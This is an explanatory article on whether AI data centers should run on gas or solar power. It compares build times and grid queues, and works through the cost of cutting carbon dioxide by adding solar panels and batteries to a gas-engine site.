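Advocates of renewables say that solar farms and batteries are now the fastest power sources to build. S&P Global also says solar power is relatively quick to develop and getting cheaper, and thinks Google's clean energy strategy makes business sense because it protects the company from swings in fuel prices. In its letter, the Senate committee asked Meta why it relied primarily on gas for data centers in Ohio and El Paso when developers of other large projects had chosen renewables or nuclear power, or planned to capture 90% of their carbon emissions.

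Supporters of gas reply that data centers need power around the clock. Gartner argued in 2024 that only hydroelectric, fossil and nuclear plants could provide that, at least until storage improves. Meta's executives say slow grid connections and permits are delaying clean projects, and the company says it may use gas where utilities can't deliver electricity fast enough.

A solar farm takes less time to build than a large gas plant, but if it needs a grid connection, it waits in the same queue as other projects. Off-grid solar with batteries takes only slightly longer than piston engines, and much less time than many newly ordered gas turbines. For a company starting today, gas is months faster than solar at most, and sometimes no faster. The main advantages of gas are that it works at night and fits on a small site.

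A data center could use both piston engines and solar power. Suppose a 1 GW site has enough engines to run without the sun, but gets half its electricity from solar panels and batteries at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Because the site still needs all its engines, each megawatt-hour of solar power saves only the fuel, about $29. The solar power therefore costs an extra $31 per megawatt-hour, or about $109 million a year for 3.5 TWh, and cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 1.6 million tons a year. That is about $68 per ton, and only 1.4% of the $7.9 billion a year that the chips and buildings cost. The owner can easily afford it, provided there is land nearby.

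An owner can also open a data center on gas power and add solar panels later, so it doesn't have to run on gas for decades. But once the gas engines are paid for, their electricity costs little more than the fuel. Without a binding climate target or a rule requiring emissions to be counted hour by hour, the owner has little financial reason to build a solar farm that must compete with that price.
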